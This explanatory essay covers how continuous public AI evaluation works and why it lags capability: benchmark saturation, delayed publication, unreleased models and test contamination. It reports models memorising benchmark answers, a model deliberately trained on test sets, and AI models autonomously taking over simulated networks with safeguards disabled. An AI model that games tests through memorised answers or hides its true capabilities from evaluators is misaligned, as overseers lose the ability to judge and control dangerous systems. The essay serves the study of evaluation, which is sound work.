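# Continuous public evaluation of AI capabilities: how it works and why it falls behind

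## What continuous public evaluation is

Continuous public evaluation means repeatedly testing AI systems, updating the tests as the systems improve, and publishing the results so that people outside the companies can see what AI can do. The tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do rather than what it tends to do.

### Why developers have to test their own models

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and generate text. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data, and the models acquire abilities that the developers did not plan individually. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how and why models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict, "even for developers". So a company has to test a newly trained model to learn what it can do.

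General-purpose AI systems are harder to evaluate than narrow ones. People who tested Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to test only one game, but users of a language model can combine tasks however they like. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Burden describes a task by the ways its instances vary, which for a maze are its width, height, wall layout and goal location. The number of test cases needed to keep the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of these dimensions. With ten settings per dimension, three dimensions make a thousand combinations and six make a million. Evaluators can test only a sample and must predict performance on the rest, which is why Burden treats prediction as the core of evaluation.

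It is less obvious what they should predict from. Let π be a system, μ one instance of a task, and R(π, μ) the result of a single try, such as 1 for a solved maze and 0 for a failure. The system's performance on that instance is the expected result, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], or roughly its success rate over many tries. Averaging over all the mazes in a test gives the usual percentage score, but 80% on easy mazes may reflect less ability than 50% on hard ones. Burden therefore separates performance from capability, a property of the system that explains its scores, such as the largest maze it solves reliably. Swapping in harder mazes will change the percentage but should not change an estimate of that size, which makes the estimate more useful to anyone who plans to keep changing the test.

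### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. GLUE, a well-known benchmark of language-understanding tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, although its creators had thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021).

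Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers get into a system's training data and inflate its score. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) illustrates this with BrokenBench, an invented benchmark released in 2024 that asks AI systems to find security flaws in real programs. By 2026, programmers have fixed most of the flaws and written about them online, so a system trained that year scores better partly because it has memorised the published fixes.

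A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. A bare model can only suggest a correction to a program. With a scaffold that opens files, runs the program and returns the error messages, the same model can test a correction and revise it if it fails. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability. Prompts matter too. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy for the same model on the same task ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the details of the prompt.

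Legibility is how far people outside a developer can know and understand what its systems can do. It can be low even when the developer publishes a lot. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, against 54.8% for its Mythos Preview model (the blogger thezvi discusses these figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Outsiders could read the scores but had no way to run Model 2. METR, an organisation that tests other developers' AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that an earlier Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

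### The working cycle

A continuous framework repeats seven steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Experts write tasks and confirm that each has a correct answer that a test-taker can reach. If they stop, the framework goes on measuring the skills of a few years ago.
2. People attempt the same tasks, which gives a human baseline, usually a success rate or a time taken. Without one, nobody can say whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a competent professional's.
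3. Evaluators run each new model, normally with several complete attempts, or rollouts, per task. When this lapses, the ranking describes models that most people no longer use.
4. Someone checks the runs for broken tasks, crashed tools and answers copied from the internet. Otherwise a software fault passes for a lack of ability, and a copied answer for a skill.
5. Statisticians put the results on a common scale, which requires some tasks to stay the same from one version of the test to the next. If they do not, a fall from 80% to 60% could mean a weaker model or a harder test.
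6. The evaluators publish. If they don't, what they have learned stays with them and the developer.
7. Worn-out tasks retire, either because every good model solves them or because the answers have leaked. Left in place, they push up all the scores and hide the differences between models.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* compares the result to a consumer price index, for which statisticians keep revising a basket of goods to match what people buy. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the risk in revising. An index is useful only if this year's figure can be compared with last year's, and every change to the basket puts that at risk.

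### What "continuous" and "public" can mean

Projects that call themselves continuous, living or dynamic may update different things. Some keep their tasks and add each new model as it appears, so their rankings stay current until the tasks saturate. Others add new tasks. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how LiveBench takes questions from recent news articles and research papers and withholds the newest ones. Among benchmarks that add tasks, *DeepFact* (2026) distinguishes those that target the weaknesses of current models, those that follow changes in the world and those that collect new questions from real users. It then adds its own variant, in which auditors keep correcting the answer key.

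"Continuous" can also mean testing one model during training, before release and for as long as people use it. Testing after release is useful even if the model itself stays the same, because the scaffolds and prompts used with it change. A model that failed a task in January may succeed in June when run inside better software.

"Public" is equally ambiguous. It may refer to the results, the tasks or the methods, and the case for openness differs between them. Publishing the results does not compromise the test. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it also lets developers train on the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) created an extreme case of this by deliberately building "cheating" models, trained on the test sets of all ten parts of a popular open benchmark. Keeping the tasks secret reduces such leaks but, as *EvalSafetyGap*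 (2026) points out, also limits what outsiders can audit. Publishing the methods (the prompts, scaffold, budget and scoring code) gives away few answers and lets others repeat the procedure on their own tasks.

Evaluators should probably publish results and methods immediately, and publish each task once they stop using it. This is feasible for benchmarks with a steady supply of new questions.

### Dynabench and HELM

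Facebook's AI laboratory opened Dynabench, a web platform for language tasks, in September 2020. In each round, the organisers put one or more of the best current models online, annotators wrote examples meant to fool them, and other people checked the examples. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes an enthusiastic restaurant review with the line "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon", which a model might classify as a complaint. Once newer models could handle most of the examples that had fooled the old ones, a new round could start with the newer models as targets.

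The measure of progress was the validated model error rate, which is the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the number of examples. In the first four tasks, this rate ranged from 33% for judging whether one sentence follows from another (about 170,000 examples) to 44% for detecting hate speech (about 41,000 examples). Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, because the target models and interfaces differed.

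Meta AI said that the process "cannot saturate". Another round is always possible, but the errors get harder to find, which makes each useful question more expensive. In Adversarial NLI, an earlier dataset built in the same way, crowd workers in the later rounds fooled the model less than one time in ten. Each example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in similar static datasets. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to grow as models improved, and they expected to need expert linguists.

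They also considered the objection that annotators might fix on one weakness of one model, so that later models lose abilities which earlier rounds had tested. They proposed testing on every round, perhaps giving recent ones more weight. They called the difficulty of comparing results on a changing benchmark "probably the main hurdle" to adoption, but replied that machine translation researchers already worked with a new test set every year. Yearly test sets seem fine for ranking systems within a year, but are little help to someone who wants to know how much AI has improved over three. Most of the platform's tasks also reported no human performance when *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined it.

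Dynabench then broadened with *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), which let users set up a new task by writing a short configuration file. The engineering consortium MLCommons took over the platform's development and planned to use it to host competitions on dataset quality. MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. Its *Data-centric ML* lists a "sustainable funding model" for the research among the working group's objectives. The chart of saturating benchmarks that made the Dynabench paper famous is "hopelessly outdated", according to *Plotting Progress in AI* from Contextual AI, a company Kiela co-founded.

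Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models started HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 because developers were each choosing their own tests. Liang and colleagues found that the average prominent model had results on only 17.9% of the scenarios they considered central, and that some major models had no datasets in common. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%, at a cost of about $38,000 in commercial fees plus computing time for the open models. HELM had 42 scenarios, including 16 core ones on which it measured accuracy and, where possible, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

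The team released every prompt and model output. It called HELM a "living benchmark" and intended to keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. All models received the same simple prompts, which made the comparison fair but the elicitation weak. Liang and colleagues say that more sophisticated prompting would have produced stronger results.

HELM kept expanding for some years. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists offshoots for images, audio and medicine, and the group released an Arabic leaderboard as late as December 2025. The project went into maintenance on 1 June 2026. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the code as best they can, and the leaderboards stay online but receive no new evaluations. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw old models or change the interfaces HELM uses to reach them.

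The two best-known early attempts both had trouble with upkeep. HELM's policy gives no reason for the change, though it mentions the maintainers' lack of time. RAND, a policy research organisation, has called for standing evaluation capacity, which neither project had.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between what evaluations need to show to inform decisions and what they can currently show. The idea comes from *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that tests systems it did not build. Writing about safety evaluations of the most advanced models, Apollo argued that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" more narrowly, to mean that benchmark results alone fail to predict real-world usefulness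 or risk.

Apollo's argument starts from the decisions that evaluations inform. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies that tie safeguards and releases to whether particular capabilities are detected, and the EU's AI Act refers to "high impact capabilities" that evaluators are to identify with appropriate tools. Some of the tests these rules depend on did not exist in 2024. The others covered a small part of each risk and worked as spot checks. Apollo bases this last claim on conversations with people in the field and acknowledges that it conducted no systematic interviews.

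A good test suite can take a small team several months to build, and it may still be faulty. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, was already in wide use when reviewers found that many of the problems were underspecified or impossible to solve. Skilled engineers had to go through them by hand to produce a corrected version. Apollo estimates that running tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort, so a funder who pays only for the runs leaves most of the work unfunded.

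Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, is a deeper difficulty. When a model fails a test, evaluators cannot say how hard they tried to make it succeed, so they cannot set an upper limit on what other people could get it to do. Apollo compares this with jailbreaking, the use of clever prompts to get around a model's safeguards, because developers search for such prompts before release but users usually still find one within hours or days.

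Apollo expected the gap to widen without a deliberate effort to close it. More capable models can do more things that need testing, and the tests have to be longer and more complex. The stakes also rise, because a result that delays a product by months gives its developer a reason to dispute the test, possibly in court. Apollo still thought the gap could be closed with more money for building tests, more research into how to build them and stronger commercial incentives.

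Commenters on the essay objected mainly to that optimism. One reader asked why anyone should be sure that effective evaluations are possible even in principle, and suspected wishful thinking. Another argued that declaring that a system definitely cannot do something, whatever elicitation techniques people invent later, would require something close to a complete science of AI, which no number of tests that only observe a system from outside can provide.

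The author's reply distinguished strict guarantees from probabilistic predictions. A strict guarantee would be almost a mathematical proof that a model will not behave in a certain way even under future techniques, and the author agreed that this is out of reach. A probabilistic prediction gives a range of likely capability. For example, evaluators might estimate how capable a determined group could make a model by spending a million dollars on improving it over four years. If the upper 95% bound of the estimate crosses an agreed threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous, even though no test has shown the dangerous capability. To make such estimates, evaluators would record the money, labour and computing they put into elicitation, measure how capability grew with that effort, and extrapolate to ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much.

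This answers the objection only if elicitation improves in a regular way. A third commenter suggested that new techniques might instead routinely multiply a model's abilities, with some models gaining tenfold and others nothing, which would make the range too wide to use. Nobody knew which was the case. The author admitted that the argument was not conclusive and rested partly on a reading of past progress, but added that if good evaluations are impossible, it would be better to find out soon. Settling the question requires testing the same models repeatedly as scaffolds and prompts improve, and checking earlier forecasts against what those models turned out to do.

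## How measurement falls behind capability

There are three separate reasons why outsiders learn late what AI can do. Tests reach their ceiling, after which a better model no longer gets a better score. Results take time to publish, and by then a newer model has often replaced the one studied. And the strongest models are not public, so most evaluators cannot test them. These delays add up, but each needs a different remedy: harder tests, faster publication, and access to unreleased models for more evaluators.

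### Tests reach their ceiling

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature. They dropped those with unclear scoring, outdated results or too little use, and brought in others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. This left 60 benchmarks, all text-only. Twenty-three researchers annotated them, and the analysis covered 14 properties, including a benchmark's age, its number of questions, who wrote them and whether the test data were public.

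Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. This definition doesn't depend on human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ from each other. If the top models cluster at a low score, the researchers call this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

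To turn this into a number, they take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the difference by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

The saturation index is then S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

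The index depends heavily on m, the effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the actual number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%. With the square root, m is 100, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which is high. With the actual number, m is 10,000, the standard error is 0.44 points, R is 4.5 and the index is practically zero.

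On the square-root setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking therefore looks solid, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice. Their caution is defensible, because the HELM team found that changing the prompt can move a score by far more than sampling error. The index also ignores the second half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 may have stagnated at a low level.

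The share of saturated benchmarks rose with age, from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the size effect follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The age effect may be stronger than it looks, because the sample included only benchmarks with reasonably current results, and people tend to stop updating the results of a test that every good model passes. The 42.9% figure for the newest benchmarks suggests that a benchmark's useful life is often less than two years.

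The study's main conclusion about design is that expert curation prolongs a benchmark's useful life, but hiding the test data does not. At comparable ages, expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and a few, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long exposure. Akhtar and colleagues are tentative about this because the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older. The evidence on secrecy is even weaker, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to detect anything but a large difference, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

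A held-out test, whose tasks evaluators keep secret, may saturate just as fast as a public one, because secrecy does not stop models from getting better at the tasks. People do have more reason to believe its scores, though.

Other common safeguards against saturation did no better. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or similar formats. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

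Saturation can be good news, because if every leading model passes a valid test, the models can do the task. But a plateau can also come from faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that engineers had corrected by hand. OpenAI found that many of the problems models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. Someone who saw only the flat scores might have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

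Tests of hacking ability have become too easy especially fast. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". In the same article, David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater was describing his own product, so his claim deserves some caution, but a better documented case supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that no public benchmark for exploiting software flaws was hard enough to measure the model. Researchers then released a harder one, ExploitBench, that spring. Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it by the time OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September.

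ExploitBench had thus lasted a few months. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer tasks may have been harder, or the model may have seen material about the older flaws during training, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, provides a dated record of one evaluator trying to stay ahead of model capabilities. It builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can take one over without human help. Unlike shorter security puzzles, these networks test whether a model can complete a long operation.

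| Results published | Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
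| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model first managed it in April. A month later, The Decoder reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded twice as often and become the first to succeed on both of the networks AISI then had.

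AISI responded with harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

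The test conditions limit what the results show about real networks. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no defenders watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

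AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

Zero Energy still distinguishes the two Astra models, although both passed every completed run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Evaluators who record time and cost as well as success can keep a test useful for longer. But they can no longer use it to show something that the best models fail to do, which is often what decision-makers want to know.

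### Results appear late

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. That is quick for a detailed security evaluation. The Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day, almost three months after that model was unveiled.

Academic research is much slower. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They searched a large research index for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that reported a quantitative test of at least one named model. A language model extracted the details, mostly from titles and abstracts, and the researchers checked its work against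 a sample they had coded by hand.

To measure how far behind a paper was, the study used the Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the ECI of the best publicly available model at the time of the test, minus that of the best model the paper tested. Across the 12,668 papers with a calculable gap, the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one product tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. By a rougher proxy in calendar time, the median paper was 10.3 months behind.

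The 10.45 figure has a weakness, which is that most papers never say when they ran their tests. Only 18.4% of those with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Different assumptions give quite different medians:

| Assumed date of the test, where the paper gives none | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
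| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers are not a random sample. For example, medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers. The typical paper probably tested a model that was already behind, by between half and slightly more than all of the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

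A reader faces a larger gap than the researchers did, because better models come out while the paper is under review. The 14.84 in the table is a rough estimate of the gap at publication, and the gap keeps growing for as long as people cite the paper. The gap at publication is also widening, by an estimated 4.07 points per year. GPT-4o was still the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

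Slowness explains only part of the gap. Some researchers also tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, perhaps because the weaker one was cheaper or free. Gringras and Salahshoor call this tier lag and put its median at 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers where it could occur. The median is sensitive to a single date, because about two thirds of these papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart, and 90 days was the cut-off for counting two models as siblings. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to match the date OpenAI gives, reduces the median to 8.54.

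Studies of old models would do little harm if readers knew which models were tested. But an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a 2026 clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no tools and no extended reasoning. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably decides that no AI system can do the job. Nobody has been dishonest, but the doctor never learns which model was tested or with what settings.

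The original paper often omits how the model was set up. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether the researchers had turned this feature on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had been given any.

The audit does not establish that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models. Some of the failures would surely persist. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions use weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no support for this (estimated difference −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Outdated models therefore seem to be as common in papers that claim success as in papers that claim failure. This matters less for claims of success,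 because a newer model can usually do what an older one could, but a claim that AI cannot do something may go out of date within months.

### The strongest models are not public

The frontier in that audit includes only models that anyone could use or buy, so the gap it measured leaves out unreleased models. The lag behind unreleased models is the hardest to measure, because outsiders usually learn of a model only when its developer discloses it.

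Some dates give a minimum for this lag. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the model with the best results on AISI's networks was one that Anthropic was holding back from general release. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk for Astra, which it described as "an upcoming model". It unveiled Astra on 3 September. OpenAI must have had a working version for some time before the August assessment, but these dates don't show how long.

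Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 leads Mythos Preview by eight points on the company's own test, but outsiders also cannot convert that lead into months or into points on a public index. The third lag therefore has only a known direction and a lower bound of days or weeks, while the other two have at least rough estimates.

### Can a fixed benchmark still set an upper limit?

Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in early 2026 that these problems undermine the use of benchmarks to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Developers need this limit if their safety policies tie releases to dangerous capabilities. They can establish it with a test that a dangerous model would pass and the new model fails, but not with a benchmark that every leading model passes.

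Chan cites a series of tests that once set upper limits on what AI could do but no longer do. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was very hard for AI in early 2024 and close to saturated about a year later. Evaluators turned to longer tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, and these provided upper limits for a while. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model failed too few tasks for METR to estimate the limit of its ability with any precision.

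Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6. Earlier models had failed tests of whether they could do an entry-level researcher's work, so the company could rule that ability out. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

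Chan agrees that people can always respond by writing harder tests, but each round is more expensive, and more money can't fully make up for the time the tests take to build. The human baselines for 50 very long tasks could alone cost more than a million dollars. A test may also saturate before its makers have finished it. Chan wrote this before AISI used Zero Energy, which took five months to build and gave no upper limit for the Astra models on its first use.

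If AI keeps improving at the current rate, Chan expects that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced systems. Even improved tests can set a reassuring upper limit on capabilities only while the systems are not yet dangerous. Once they are, an accurate test will show that.

Readers of the argument replied that evaluators could publish a batch of unsolved mathematical problems and give them to several models on the same day. No model could have memorised the answers, and the comparison would be fair. Each problem could be used only once, since its solution may then enter the training data. Another reader doubted how far such results generalise, because proving theorems, like playing chess or Go, involves searching a well-defined space, unlike most human work.

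A proof of an open conjecture is about as strong a demonstration of ability as a test can give. But failure to find one is very little evidence that a model is safe, because the conjecture may be far harder than anything the model would need to do to cause serious harm. Testing models on unsolved problems can therefore provide a lot of information about their capabilities without establishing an upper limit.

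Trying AI on real work that needs doing anyway, as another reader suggested, has a similar strength. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can summarise its records will learn more from a pilot than from any benchmark. But evaluators cannot ethically try out dangerous abilities for real, so they have to use simulations like AISI's. Pilots are also slow. Chan notes that studies of how much AI helps people with a task can take months and so are subject to the publication lag. And a failed pilot, like a failed test, does not establish an upper limit on what a system can do.

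Security evaluations from late 2026 show that a failed test may not reveal the limit of a model's abilities. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's test on a different hardened network, with some accidental extra access, the same model succeeded in every completed run. The findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, but it would have been overconfident to treat Irregular's result as an upper limit on what the model could do to a well-defended network.

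In cybersecurity, Chan's forecast seems to have come true early. Some tests from 2026 are not yet saturated, such as the rebuilt ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. The test can still distinguish between models, but that score cannot rule out a dangerous capability in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself rates at its highest level of cyber risk. AISI's results support that rating. The forecast remains open for other dangerous capabilities, and the case of Opus 4.6 suggests that it may come true next for automated AI research.

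## Keeping test tasks new and unseen

Harder tasks keep a benchmark useful for longer only if models have not already seen the answers. A memorised answer gets the same mark as one the model worked out, so contamination is harder to notice than saturation.

### How contamination happens

AI developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, where benchmark makers also publish their tasks. A developer could remove every copy of a benchmark from that data and still train on the answers. SWE-bench, for instance, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source software. The fixes are in the current version of each program, and the release notes often describe them.

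A model can benefit from having seen a test task in training without memorising the whole solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the exam problems in advance. They may not remember the answers, but they will do better than students who saw nothing. When a task is badly described, even a vague memory of it helps because it can supply the missing details.

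### How evaluators detect it

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a task is to ask it to recite the solution. If it can reproduce an unusual solution word for word when given only the task's reference number, it has almost certainly seen that solution. Some benchmark makers also put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and a model that can recite the string has probably trained on those files. But a model may have learned from a task without being able to recite it, so these checks catch only the worst cases.

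Researchers with access to training data can instead compare a model's scores on test tasks that closely resemble the data with its scores on tasks that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of programming problems, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps may overstate the effect of contamination, because problems that appear often online tend to be standard ones, which are easier.

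Leading developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly rely on dates to judge whether a model has already seen a task. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a date called its training cutoff. A model that relies on skill alone should do about as well on tasks published just after its cutoff as on those published just before. In a well-known case, LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated problems from programming contests, showed that a DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published since September 2023, around the end of the model's training. The model's scores on problems from other websites stayed fairly steady, which suggests that it had trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

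An invented example shows how much data this method needs. Suppose a model's training data end in June 2025. Evaluators give it 200 tasks from the first half of that year, of which it solves 70%, and 200 from the second half, of which it solves 55%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. The drop of 15 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

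The later tasks may simply be harder, though. To check, the evaluators run an older model whose training data end in 2024, so that it can have seen neither set. It scores 50% on the earlier tasks and 46% on the later ones. Contamination cannot explain this drop of 4 points, so the evaluators subtract it and estimate that contamination added 11 points to the newer model's score. But this estimate combines four uncertain scores instead of two, which raises the standard error to about 6.9 points. The interval now runs from −2.5 to 24.5 points, and the evidence is no longer conclusive. With 800 tasks from each period, it would run from about 4 to 18. (These intervals treat the four scores as independent. Because both models attempt the same tasks, the true intervals would usually be somewhat narrower.)

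The method also depends on knowing a model's training cutoff. Developers often continue training a model on newer material after the main stage, and they do not always say so. An agent with internet access can also look up an answer during the test, whatever its cutoff.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had contaminated tasks and faulty ones, and the two problems made each other worse. In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a bug report or feature request and the program's code from before programmers addressed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. To pass, the change must satisfy tests that the old program failed, without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

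Developers began to routinely report the score when announcing models. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. A further team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, had serious faults:

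| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the task did not ask for | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one |
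| Other | 5.1% | |

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Any score above 84% would have to include lucky guesses or remembered answers.

OpenAI had already seen signs that GPT-5.2 was remembering answers. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

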